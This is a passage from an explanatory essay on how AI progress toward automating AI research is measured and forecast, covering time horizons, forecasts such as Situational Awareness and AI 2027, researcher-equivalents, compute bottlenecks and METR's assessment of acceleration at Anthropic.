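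The slowdown found in the original trial appears to be out of date. METR began a larger trial with newer tools in August 2025 and says the data suggest that more recent models speed developers up materially. The raw estimates, published in February 2026, were more modest. Developers from the original trial took 18% less time with AI, and newly recruited ones took 4% less, but both confidence intervals included a small slowdown.

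METR thinks the true speed-up was probably larger, because the trial tended to miss the people and jobs that AI helped most. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Others joined but held back the jobs they expected AI to speed up. Suppose a developer has ten jobs, and AI would halve the time for five of them and make no difference to the rest. If the developer submits only the five that AI wouldn't speed up, the trial will show no effect from AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which made it easier to turn down a job that would be tedious without AI.

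Running several agents in parallel also makes the time per job hard to define. A developer who runs agents on three jobs at once and finishes them all in two hours might record two hours for each, although the average is 40 minutes. If each job would have taken an hour and a half by hand, the recorded times would show a slowdown, even though the developer finished four and a half hours of work in two. METR is now exploring automated analysis of records from coding agents, which wouldn't require barring anyone from using AI. As with OpenAI's data, a person or a program would still have to estimate how long the work would have taken without AI.

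## What do these units do to forecasts of automated research?

In *Situational Awareness*, a widely read forecast of automated AI research, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner (2024) measured progress by schooling. He wrote that AI had gone from roughly a preschooler's abilities to a smart high-schooler's in the four years between GPT-2 and GPT-4. He expected another jump of the same size by 2027, which would take AI to the level of an AI researcher. According to AGI Friday's *Retrospective Book Review*, he meant a system able to do all the work of an AI researcher or engineer.

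### The school ladder

*Summary of Situational Awareness* lists the abilities used to match each model to a school level. GPT-2 could sometimes put together basic sentences. GPT-3, the elementary schooler, could do some simple tasks when the instructions were clear. GPT-4 could write complicated working code and long coherent essays, and answer fairly hard mathematics questions.

Aschenbrenner based his date on the growth of "effective compute", which combines the computing used to train a model with the efficiency of the training methods. Each was growing about threefold a year, so effective compute grew about tenfold a year. He added gains from "unhobbling", such as turning a chatbot into an agent. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* (Dubach, 2026) reports his total as roughly five tenfold increases between GPT-4 and 2027, which Aschenbrenner equated with the jump from GPT-2 to GPT-4.

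The forecast therefore assumes that equal growth in compute brings equal gains in ability. It also assumes that the step from high-schooler to AI researcher is no larger than the step from preschooler to high-schooler. School years only rank pupils, so they can't be used to compare the sizes of these steps. Age doesn't support the assumption either. A preschooler is about four and a high-schooler about 17, so an equal step in age leads to a 30-year-old, and most 30-year-olds could not do AI research. Lawfare calls the comparison between GPT-4 and a bright high-schooler the argument's first "leap of faith". GPT-4's time horizon was only 3.5 minutes, while a good pupil can spend weeks on a science project.

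Time horizons offer a rough check on the size of the jump. Going from GPT-2's two seconds to GPT-4's 3.5 minutes took 6.7 doublings. Another 6.7 doublings gives about six hours, which GPT-5.2 roughly matched in December 2025. This second jump came earlier than Aschenbrenner projected, but it didn't produce an automated researcher. By September 2026 the best models were 9.4 doublings above GPT-4, and METR still thought in November that Claude Mythos 5.2 was unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research. Aschenbrenner's date may still turn out to be right, but AI will then have needed a much bigger jump than he projected, at least as measured by time horizon.

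### From a working week to a working year

A time-horizon forecast needs a current horizon H, a doubling time T, and a horizon H\* that the forecaster thinks is enough for automated research. If the doubling time stays constant,

months to go = T · log₂(H\* / H)

GPT-6 Astra had a horizon of about 40 hours in September 2026. Suppose that automated research requires a horizon of one work year, or 2,000 hours. That is 50 times as long, or 5.6 doublings. At METR's latest doubling time of 3.6 months, models would reach that horizon in about 20 months, around May 2028. At the seven-month doubling time METR found for 2019 to 2025, they would take about 40 months, until the end of 2029.

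| Horizon assumed to be enough | Doublings from 40 hours | At 3.6 months each | At 7 months each |
|---|---|---|---|
| One work month (160 hours) | 2.0 | 7 months | 14 months |
| One work year (2,000 hours) | 5.6 | 20 months | 40 months |
| Ten work years (20,000 hours) | 9.0 | 32 months | 63 months |

Two extrapolations from early 2026 show how much forecasts depend on the assumed doubling time. In *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, the journalist Timothy B. Lee (2026) assumed a doubling every six or seven months, which put 40-hour tasks in 2027 and month-long tasks in 2028. Astra reached 40 hours before 2027 began. *METR Time Horizons* used a doubling time of 3.5 months and projected horizons of about six months in early 2028. Astra is almost exactly on that path, since a 40-hour horizon growing at that rate would reach six work months in January 2028.

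The forecaster who made that faster projection didn't expect it to hold. Part of the recent speed-up came from companies rapidly increasing the computing they use for reinforcement learning, and they can't keep increasing it that fast once it makes up a large share of their total computing. If the doubling time returned to seven months in September 2026, six-month horizons would arrive around May 2029 instead.

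### Putting in the errors

The current horizon is uncertain. METR's Joel Becker told Lee that adding or removing a single task could have changed the first estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 from about 14.5 hours to eight or 20. Eight and 20 hours are 1.3 doublings apart, so one task could move a forecast by five months at the fast rate or nine at the slow one.

A constant overstatement delays the forecast by a larger but fixed amount. If benchmark horizons are 33 times too long for real research, as Naam calculated, the forecast needs another five doublings, which take 18 months at the fast rate or 35 at the slow one. The forecast date for a one-work-year horizon then moves to late 2029 or the end of 2032. If the horizons are only four times too long, the delay is 7 to 14 months.

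A difference in growth rates does more damage. Suppose the gap is g today, and horizons double every T_b months on benchmarks and every T_r months in real work. After t months the gap is

g · 2^(t/T_b − t/T_r)

If the time horizon on real work doubles every 7.2 months, half as fast as on the benchmark, a 33-fold gap between the two grows to 330-fold in two years. When the benchmark horizon reaches a work year, the horizon on real work would be about a day, and it would not reach a work year until 2033. No fixed correction to the benchmark would predict this, because the gap keeps growing.

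OpenAI's internal success rates aren't enough to determine which kind of error this is. On the curves fitted to them earlier, the 50% horizon doubled in about five months, so the gap would double roughly every 13 months. The 80% horizon was on course to double in 19 months, so the gap for that horizon would double in less than five months. Two months of data from a changing mix of tasks can't support a projection over several years.

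The formula also treats every doubling between 40 and 2,000 hours as an equal step for AI. Nguyen and Fithian's curve is nearly flat between 3 and 25 minutes, which shows that doublings need not be equal steps.

### Does a researcher's job have a length?

Forecasters would still have to use judgement to set the threshold H\*, even with perfect measurements. Cotra doubts that length means the same thing for very long tasks as for short ones, because longer tasks tend to be easier to divide. People can't usefully split an hour of debugging between them, because each action depends on the last. An eight-hour task such as writing a simple browser game can be divided, but the parts keep affecting one another. A month-long project often goes better with a written plan and several people, and a project of several years nearly always has to be broken up.

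In the extreme case, an AI system that could consistently do 80-hour tasks could work on a project of any size. Some agents would divide up the work, others would do the pieces, and all would keep careful records. Eighty hours is one doubling above Astra's horizon, but that horizon is measured at a 50% success rate, and doing tasks consistently requires a much higher one. Cotra thinks this division of labor probably won't fully work, because dividing a six-month project so precisely might take two months. The threshold would then be about 320 hours, three doublings above Astra's horizon. She also reports a colleague's proposal to measure difficulty by the calendar time a large team would need. A project that takes one person a year but a team two weeks would count as a two-week task.

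The threshold might also be impossible to state in hours. An experienced researcher may need only ten minutes to see that an experiment isn't worth running. A system without that judgement could finish year-long programming projects and still waste most of a laboratory's computing power.

### The model behind *AI 2027*

The *AI 2027* scenario, published in April 2025, describes AI companies automating their own research during 2027. In *Timelines Forecast*, Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) explain the dates by forecasting when a "superhuman coder" will arrive. This is a system that does any coding task as well as an AI company's best engineer but 30 times as fast. It must also be cheap enough for the company to run 30 times as many copies as it has research engineers. The definition doesn't require the system to choose which experiments to run.

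The simpler of their two methods extends METR's trend. It starts from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 80% horizon of 15 minutes, with a doubling time of 4.5 months. Jurkovic thought a horizon of about 1.5 work months would be enough. Lifland's median estimate of the horizon needed was ten work years, with an 80% range from one month to 1,200 years.

Lifland thought a superhuman coder would need a horizon of about six months on real work, measured against the best engineers with strong incentives. He raised this to ten years on METR's scale, 20 times as long, because METR's tasks have clearer feedback than real ones and its baseliners were less expert and knew less about the code. A gap like Naam's would therefore not have surprised him much. Jurkovic put more weight on the baseliners' own horizon of about 90 minutes, which suggests that AI could outperform people at many coding tasks without a very long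 horizon.

Both forecasters also gave substantial weight, 45% for Lifland and 40% for Jurkovic, to growth faster than exponential, with each doubling taking 10% less time than the one before. They argued that a person who can manage a one-month project needs few new skills for a two-month one, whereas going from one day to two is harder. They also pointed out that horizons had recently been doubling faster. If the first doubling takes T months, n doublings take

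T + 0.9T + 0.9²T + … = 10T(1 − 0.9ⁿ)

| Horizon required | Doublings from 15 minutes | Steady doubling | Each doubling 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jurkovic: 1.5 work months | 9.9 | 45 months | 29 months |
| Lifland: ten work years | 16.3 | 73 months | 37 months |
| Infinite | no limit | never | 45 months |

These times are counted from March 2025 and leave out AI's help with AI research. The full model includes that help, which brings the dates forward. Both forecasters' medians from this method fell in 2027. Their overall medians, which allow for factors outside the models, were 2028 for Jurkovic and 2030 for Lifland.

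### A curve that reaches infinity

Critics objected to the last row of the table. With T at 4.5 months, the sum cannot exceed 45 months, so the curve gives AI an infinite horizon by December 2028, whatever horizon it starts from. If Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon had been one second instead of 15 minutes, Lifland's ten-year threshold would come only five months later. If that horizon were overstated 33-fold, the threshold would come about three months later, compared with 23 months later at a steady 4.5-month doubling time. Errors in the unit have so little effect on the forecast only because of the assumed shape of the curve.

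Lifland answers that the starting point and the curve aren't independent. The case for faster-than-exponential growth is stronger at long horizons, he argues, so anyone who starts from a one-second horizon should consider it less likely. In May 2025 he changed the model to make such growth more probable as horizons lengthen, which added five months to the median from the time-horizon method. Accounting better for diminishing returns to research added another 13 months. Together with smaller changes, these revisions moved the median from August 2027 to February 2029.

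Lifland and Jurkovic made further corrections in December 2025. They withdrew an argument for the faster curve, which was that companies had been releasing models sooner after training them. They also acknowledged a bug that had overstated how much AI would speed up research along the way. The bug shifted the model's median by about nine months. Finally, they added a warning that the forecast relies substantially on intuitive judgement.

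Later results don't show which curve is right, although the curves' predicted dates for reaching Lifland's threshold are three years apart. For September 2026, 18 months after the start, steady doubling predicts an 80% horizon of four hours and the faster curve predicts about seven. Astra's 80% horizon is probably between four and ten hours, which fits both curves.

### The same method and a later date

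Lifland put more weight on the second method, called benchmarks-and-gaps. It estimates when AI systems will match the best humans on the research tasks in RE-Bench, then adds time for each remaining gap between those tasks and the job. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, also adopted this method. Its *Superhuman Coding in AI 2027* gives a median forecast of January 2032, compared with 2027 for Jurkovic and 2028 for Lifland. The table shows each forecaster's median for the gaps, in months of progress at the 2024 rate.

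| Gap | Jurkovic | Lifland | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer tasks | 16 | 18 | 13 |
| Working without outside feedback | 3 | 6 | 18 |
| Complex codebases | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| Speed, cost and everything else | 11 | 16 | 33 |
| Sum | 33 | 43 | 75 |

Adding medians gives only a rough total, but FutureSearch's later date clearly comes from gaps other than task length, where it expected the shortest delay. Task length is the only gap that a time horizon measures directly, so a perfect measurement of hours would have done little to bring these forecasts closer together.

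*Comments on AI 2027* objects that people are bad at listing what a job requires, so they notice missing requirements only after AI has met the ones they listed. A reply there says that earlier benchmarks were more obviously far from the real job, but concedes that people once thought chess required general intelligence. The *AI 2027* forecasters and some of their critics later agreed in the magazine Asterisk that there is an important gap between benchmark scores and real-world usefulness, though they disagree about its size.

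### Moving away from hours

In April 2026, the AI Futures Project still used the time horizon as its main evidence. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) forecast when AI would reach "automated coder", the point at which an AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, moved his median from late 2029 to mid-2028 after cutting his estimate of the horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to four, and the 80% horizon he thought necessary from three years to one.

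If the 80% horizon follows a plain exponential from Opus 4.6's 70 minutes, the shorter doubling time moves the forecast date 18 months earlier, and the lower threshold moves it another six months. METR's measurements supported the shorter doubling time, while Kokotajlo lowered the threshold because Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

By August the project had found other anchors. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, said it was unclear which horizon corresponds to an automated coder, or whether any finite one does. They preferred coding uplift, meaning how many times faster software engineers work with AI than without it. If U is today's uplift and U\* the uplift an automated coder would bring, their simple version is

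months to go = T · log₂((U\* − 1) / (U − 1))

where T is now the doubling time of U − 1. Kokotajlo's medians were an uplift of 2 today, 20 for an automated coder, and a doubling time of five months. That gives 21 months, or about May 2028.

Measuring uplift instead of time horizon moves much of the uncertainty from the threshold to the starting value. Raising the threshold from 20 to 32, the typical figure in the project's full model, adds three and a half months, whereas Lifland's 80% range for the required horizon in 2025 spanned more than five years at his doubling time. But today's uplift is hard to measure. Kokotajlo treated 1.04, from METR's trial with developers, as roughly a lower bound, while Anthropic's staff reported an average of 4 in an internal survey. The formula gives 44 months with a starting value of 1.04 and 13 months with a starting value of 4.

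The project also made forecasts from AI companies' revenue, and Kokotajlo was struck that his forecasts from horizons, uplift and revenue all gave nearly the same date. But he had chosen the parameters for all three, and *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* acknowledges that the forecasters may have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views.

### The November 2026 update

Earlier in 2026, AI was speeding up research far less than the *AI 2027* scenario had predicted. In February, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) estimated that progress on measurable predictions was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace, later revised to about 75%. The newsletter Second Thoughts pointed out that the 65% mostly reflected measures such as benchmark scores and data centres. By the project's own estimate, the research speed-up was only 17% of what the scenario had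 predicted for that date.

In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) used METR's assessment of Anthropic to calculate, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, that AI progress at Anthropic was 1.7 times as fast as its historical rate. That put the speed-up five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. Less than three months earlier, the chance of this had been below 4% even in Kokotajlo's version of their model.

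All the update's authors now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. They define this as the point when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

| Evidence extrapolated | Superhuman AI researcher |
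|---|---|
| Research taste, the ability to choose good experiments | July or September 2027 |
| Staff reports of how much AI increases their output | mid-2028 |
| Share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | late 2027 |
| Software research speed-up per ECI point | July or December 2027 |
| Runs of the project's full model that match the 1.7 figure | February 2027 |

None of these methods uses a time horizon, so a 33-fold error in benchmark hours would not directly change any of the dates. The methods still depend on comparisons with people. The forecast from research taste extends a straight line towards the best human researchers, so, like Aschenbrenner's, it requires the steps between levels of human ability to be equal. The reports of increased output come from staff, and developers in METR's first trial misjudged the effect of AI by about 40 percentage points.

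The dates are close together partly because the methods use some of the same evidence. METR's report influenced Lifland and colleagues more than any other source, and METR said it would not be surprised if Anthropic's overall acceleration were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. Much of the other evidence comes from Anthropic's own figures. Lifland and colleagues published quickly and warn of possible modelling errors, though they think it very unlikely that any would undermine the main conclusions. If METR is right, the update is strong evidence that the project's earlier model had Anthropic progressing too slowly, but weaker evidence for a particular month in 2027.

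### When a forecast is too slow

Most of the unit errors described so far would make AI look closer to automating research than it is, but a careful forecaster can also err in the other direction. Cotra forecast a time horizon of 24 hours for the end of 2026. The trend since 2019 pointed to a little under 20 hours, and she added a few in case growth had sped up. Her 20th and 80th percentiles were 15 and 40 hours. In March, after seeing Opus 4.6's results, she judged her forecast too conservative and guessed that the time horizon would be above 100 hours by the end of the year.

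The January median forecast was too low, since Astra reached the 80th percentile in September. The March guess may be about right. Claude Fable 5.2 is eight ECI points above Astra, and if the horizon doubles every five points, its horizon would be about 120 hours.

Cotra's mistake was in the growth rate. The longest time horizon measured by January was about five hours, which becomes about 50 hours in a year if it doubles every 3.6 months. She was forecasting METR's measurement, so her error didn't depend on whether benchmark hours match hours of real work.

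The choice of success rate also affected how surprising Opus 4.6 looked. A reader of *METR Time Horizons* pointed out that the model's 80% horizon was almost on the existing trend. Its 50% horizon was twice GPT-5.2's, but its 80% horizon was only four minutes longer. Someone forecasting 80% horizons would have had little reason to revise their forecast that month.

Lifland has been wrong in both directions. In August he thought his 2030 median for a superhuman coder had been better than the earlier date from his 2025 model. By November he expected a superhuman AI researcher, a more demanding milestone, in 2027.

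### Why 2040?

Ege Erdil, a researcher who expects full automation to take much longer, debated Kokotajlo in November 2026. Erdil's median date is 2040, according to Patel (2026) in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*. Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves AI, would produce systems more competent than any human expert before 2029. Kokotajlo put the chance above 50%.

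The 2040 and 2027 forecasts differ partly because they are for different things. In an earlier interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, Erdil was forecasting AI that could do "literally everything" that people can do remotely, which is far more than AI research. A company could automate its research while AI still failed at many other jobs. The two forecasters also disagree about whether research will be automated so early, and how soon other remote work would be automated after that.

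If the horizon trend continues, no plausible threshold in hours puts full automation as late as 2040. Even at seven months per doubling, models would have a horizon of about 250,000 work years by 2040. They would reach 1,200 work years, the top of Lifland's range for the threshold, in late 2035. A median forecast of 2040 therefore requires either that the trend slows or that hours of software work don't measure what full automation needs.

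Erdil gave reasons of both kinds in an earlier discussion, when the estimate was even later. *Summary of Epoch's AI timelines podcast* reports a median of around 2055 to 2060 for US economic growth above 5% a year, a sign of very widespread automation. Erdil cited slow progress in common sense and in agency (pursuing a goal over many steps), and failures on simple tasks that depend on context. He also cited Moravec's paradox, the observation that machines often struggle with what people find easy, such as walking across a cluttered room. Evolution had a very long time to develop such skills, so they may be more complex than they feel.

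Moravec's paradox is an objection to measuring a task's difficulty by how long it takes a human. Tasks that people do quickly count as easy, even if their speed comes from abilities that AI lacks. For example, a person may take a second to notice that a colleague's instruction no longer applies, so a time-horizon suite would rank this among the easiest tasks. A model with a time horizon of a work year could still fail at it, and one such failure could ruin a long project.

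The claim that AI agency improves slowly has held up poorly for software, where agents have gone from tasks that take minutes to tasks that take a working week. It may still hold for work whose results are hard to check. Erdil also expects some classic examples of Moravec's paradox to weaken soon, predicting that by 2027 AI will be able to beat any video game on the Steam store and control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed.

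## How many researchers is an AI system worth?

A researcher-equivalent converts the work of AI agents into a number of people. Suppose that agents at a laboratory complete 400 tasks a day, each of which would have taken a researcher two hours. That is 800 hours of human work, or 100 working days of eight hours:

researcher-equivalents = tasks completed per day × human hours per task / 8

If the laboratory employs 100 researchers, the agents seem to have doubled its staff. We should expect its research to go twice as fast only if an hour of one task is worth as much as an hour of any other, enough short tasks add up to a long project, and a shortage of labour is what holds research back.

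### Is every hour worth the same?

When work takes less effort, people ask for more of it, including work they would never have done by hand. A researcher who wouldn't spend two hours making a better chart may ask an agent for ten of them. The formula credits the agent with 20 hours of work, even though the researcher didn't think any of the charts was worth two hours of effort.

Counts of code have the same weakness. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that its engineers produced eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as before, and warns that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Thomas Kwa nevertheless argued in July, in a note listed in METR's *Notes*, that the figure implies individual researchers are more than twice as productive. The simplest model of this kind treats code and all other research work as equally important:

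output = √(code × other work)

If the amount of code grows eightfold and other work is unchanged, output grows by a factor of √8, or about 2.8. But if agents use twice as many lines as a person would for the same function, the real increase in code is fourfold, and output only doubles. If half of that remaining code also does nothing for research, output rises by about 40%.

Staff surveys are no more reliable. Anthropic's employees reported an average fourfold productivity gain from AI. *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, a post on the blog of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, gives one natural interpretation of that figure. Anthropic would have to be indifferent between its technical staff working as they do now and the same staff working without AI but four times as fast, in meetings as well as in coding. According to the post, a gain that large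 is very unlikely. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report that relied partly on a staff survey, and found that the survey provided little evidence about risk, partly because the sample was small and people find such questions hard to answer accurately.

Working four times as fast is also different from having four times the people. Four researchers can't finish one debugging job in a quarter of the time, and they have to keep one another informed. It is just as uncertain how many more copies of a model would match a better model. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites older estimates which imply that one extra ECI point is worth 16–35% more copies. A model ten points better would then be worth 4.5 to 20 times as many copies.

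### Do short tasks make a long project?

A project that takes a month might consist of 20 one-day tasks, each building on the last. An agent that succeeds at 90% of such tasks would complete all 20 without a mistake only 12% of the time, since 0.9²⁰ is about 0.12. If a person catches every failure and the agent tries again, about 22 attempts should be enough.

That calculation assumes that a second attempt is as likely to succeed as the first. Nguyen and Fithian found that a model's repeated runs on one task usually all succeed or all fail, so retrying a failed task often won't help. A person may have to do two of the 20 tasks, as well as divide up the project and check the results. The agent has then done 18 days of work, but it needed a person to do the other two.

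### When AI does 80% of the work

Let f be the share of a project's labour that AI takes over, and k how many times faster AI does that share than people would. If people do the rest at their usual speed,

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/k)

Suppose AI does 80% of the work instantly. A project that took people 100 days still takes 20, so it goes five times as fast. A faster AI system can't beat that figure without taking over more of the work, a limit computer engineers call Amdahl's law. The limit rises to ten times at 90% of the work and 100 times at 99%, so automating the last few tasks matters far more than automating the first few.

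Checking the AI's work lowers the figure. Professionals in the GDPval study took 27% as long to check a model's output as they would have taken to do the work themselves. If that applied here, people would spend 20 days on their own share and about 22 on checking, and the project would go only 2.4 times as fast.

With no checking, 100 researchers and their agents would do the work of 500, so the agents would add the equivalent of 400 researchers, but only while the staff did the remaining 20% of the work. If the company dismissed its staff, no project would ever finish. The figure of 400 also assumes that all 100 people can do the remaining work. If that work is choosing research directions, and only ten of them are good at it, the gain is smaller.

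To replace the 80% with a measured figure, a company would need to know how its researchers spend their time. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, recommend that companies track this, along with researcher headcount and how they divide spending between people and computing. They think no single measure is enough.

### Experiments still need computing power

Research projects also involve waiting for experiments, which don't run faster when an agent writes the code. In a 100-day project with 40 days of waiting, an AI that made the other work five times as fast would cut those 60 days to 12. The whole project would then take 52 days, which is about 1.9 times as fast. Even if AI did all the labour instantly, the project would still take 40 days.

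| Share of time spent waiting for experiments | AI does 80% of labour | AI does all labour |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.0 times as fast | no limit |
| 20% | 2.8 | 5.0 |
| 40% | 1.9 | 2.5 |
| 60% | 1.5 | 1.7 |

Researchers with more time might design smaller experiments or drop bad ones sooner, so labour can partly replace computing. How far it can is one of the main disagreements about automated research. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) fitted two economic models to data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek for 2014 to 2024. They found that labour and computing could replace each other in one model, but that increasing either alone was of little use in the other.

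How much extra labour speeds up research depends heavily on how well it can substitute for computing. Suppose labour and computing start out equally important, and AI multiplies labour by five while computing stays the same. If they are perfect substitutes, research goes three times as fast. If output follows the square-root formula used for code, research goes 2.2 times as fast. If every experiment needs a fixed amount of both, research goes no faster.

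An episode at OpenAI suggests that computing was scarce there. On 7 August 2026 the company restricted research on its Astra models for security reasons. According to OpenAI, the computing allocated to Astra-class models in the reinforcement-learning work it analysed fell by 59% over the following week, but increases for other models offset about 85% of that decline. If OpenAI had had more chips than ideas to test, many of the freed chips would have sat idle. Coding agents also use chips, and OpenAI said in July, in a passage that Cunningham and colleagues quote, that the share of its research computing used to run them had grown 100-fold in six months.

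Some improvements also have a ceiling. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of low-level code that runs calculations on a chip. If the code already achieves 50% of the chip's possible performance, its efficiency can at most double, however many researcher-equivalents work on it.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

An evaluator can avoid most of these assumptions by measuring how fast a company's models improve. METR did this at Anthropic, where the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked from 12 August to 29 October 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and use of AI. METR took no payment but received free use of Anthropic's models. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*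 (2026) points out that METR did not have unrestricted access to the company's systems or unreleased models.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The main public evidence is the AECI, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

| Basis of the estimate | Pace compared with March 2024 to October 2025 |
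|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | about 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |
| AECI scores since October 2025 | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Alternative analyses of the scores | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 times |

The range from 1.3 to 3 is METR's judgement about the true acceleration, while the 95% interval covers only statistical uncertainty in the growth of the index. METR suggests that the figure across all developers may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that adding recent internal models raised an earlier estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9, and that someone looking only at public models could see a single jump followed by a return to the old pace.

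METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration, though other factors probably mattered in late 2025. At that share, if the pace doubled, AI alone would have raised it to about 1.8 times the old rate. METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, though researchers said they saw "signs of life" there.

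Outsiders can't check much of this because of redactions, which Anthropic said were meant to avoid helping other developers speed up. Bot Mutiny lists estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks among the material that METR saw but could not describe. The lack of detail on bottlenecks is particularly unfortunate because METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides computing power between capabilities and safety before METR reached a conclusion. The redacted evidence may well strengthen the case, but readers have to rely on METR's judgment of it.

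### Twice as fast as what?

METR's figure compares two rates, both measured in index points per year. Unlike a researcher-equivalent, it requires no assumption about what an hour is worth or whether labour limits research, because the measured pace already reflects any bottlenecks. But it does assume that index points are equal in size, which is no more certain for the AECI than for the ECI.

The figure can't be converted back into a number of researchers either. If labour is the only limit, doubling the pace takes twice as many researchers. Under the square-root formula, with fixed computing, it takes four times as many. In the project with 40 days of waiting, people would have to work six times as fast to double the pace. If waiting took up half the time, no finite amount of labour would be enough.

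Anthropic has nevertheless tied a safety threshold to a number of this kind. According to Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, the threshold is crossed if the company observes or expects progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. In a public report in August, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR calculated from the private version that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, according to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. METR judged in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the company's July models might already have crossed the threshold.

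A measurement with an interval of 1.5 to 2.8 cannot distinguish 1.97 from 2. Cotra, who did not see the unredacted assessment, thought in early November that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. On 10 November the company said in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress.

### Steady progress at Google DeepMind

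Google DeepMind, by contrast, reported in October 2026 that its AI progress had not sped up significantly, even though AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. Its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, though Gemini 4 Argon scored above that trend. The company attributed this to more computing and investment in its organisation.

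AI may have contributed to progress even if the pace stayed the same. AI companies have needed rapidly growing resources to keep progress steady, and Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that total staff at leading laboratories grew two- to threefold a year from 2023 to 2025. If each improvement is harder to find than the last, a company whose agents do a lot of useful work may only keep up its old pace. Comparing the company with its past would then give a speed-up of 1, while comparing it with the same company without AI would give a larger one. METR's figure also uses the past as its baseline, so it could understate what AI contributes.

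This may partly explain why Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the laboratory's leaders, sounded so different a month later. In an interview published on 29 November and reported by The News International, he called recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that helps to build its successors, a major factor in the company's recent gains. That could be true even if progress were no faster than before. He may also have had newer models in mind, or simply have been less cautious than the report. He gave no measurement that could decide between these explanations.

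### Does the speed-up feed itself?

A one-off doubling would bring later models forward, but a self-reinforcing acceleration would matter much more. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that doubling the efficiency of training methods adds about 4.5 ECI points to a model, and that doubling research effort doubles efficiency over the long run. For each round of improvement to be at least as large as the last, a 4.5-point gain must therefore at least double research effort, an increase of about 15% per point.

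They estimate that the actual gain since coding agents appeared is 9% per point. At that rate, 4.5 points increase research effort by only about half, and each round is smaller than the one before. They conclude that the loop was getting stronger but could not yet sustain itself. But they based the 9% on engineers' reported gains, which are unreliable, and published in September, before METR's assessment. After reading the assessment, Mowshowitz writes that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. That extrapolation assumes that the loop can already sustain itself, which a single doubling doesn't establish.

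### The intern and the researcher

OpenAI describes its goals for automated research using job titles. In October 2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced plans for an intern-level research assistant by September 2026 and an automated AI researcher by March 2028. OpenAI said on 6 September 2026 that, by its own measurements, it had met the first goal.

The stated test, well-defined research tasks of up to a few days, is more precise than most credential labels, but it doesn't specify how many such tasks the system must complete, how often, or with how much help. A success rate of either one in ten or nine in ten on three-day tasks could satisfy the wording. The October success rate for unaided work on tasks of four to eight hours, 35%, would be a poor result for a person.

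The definition also leaves out some of what a human intern does, and few employers hire interns mainly for the tasks they finish. Over a summer, an intern learns how the team works and needs less explanation each week. A good one says so when the assigned question is the wrong one. The company also finds out whether to offer the intern a permanent job.

In other ways, "intern" understates what AI agents can do. OpenAI says its agents are very good at fixing problems with internal research infrastructure. Several teams that held office hours to help researchers with their experiments have seen attendance fall, and one has stopped holding them. Experienced engineers presumably ran those sessions, a job few companies would give to an intern.

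The goal for 2028 is vaguer. OpenAI describes an automated AI researcher as a system that can work under human supervision to further progress on deep learning and alignment (making AI systems do what people intend). It has given no task length or success rate. Almost any useful agent furthers progress, so OpenAI could reasonably declare this goal met at very different levels of ability.

The important difference between the two titles is presumably who decides what to work on. OpenAI sorted its agents' output into six phases of research, from deciding what to do to communicating the results, and found that high-level planning was still a minimal fraction of it. OpenAI measured output in tokens, the short pieces of text that models produce. Tokens are a poor measure of decisions, because a plan to abandon a line of research may take one sentence while the code for the experiments takes thousands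 of lines. Still, OpenAI also says that people set its priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue.

### Doing research and judging it

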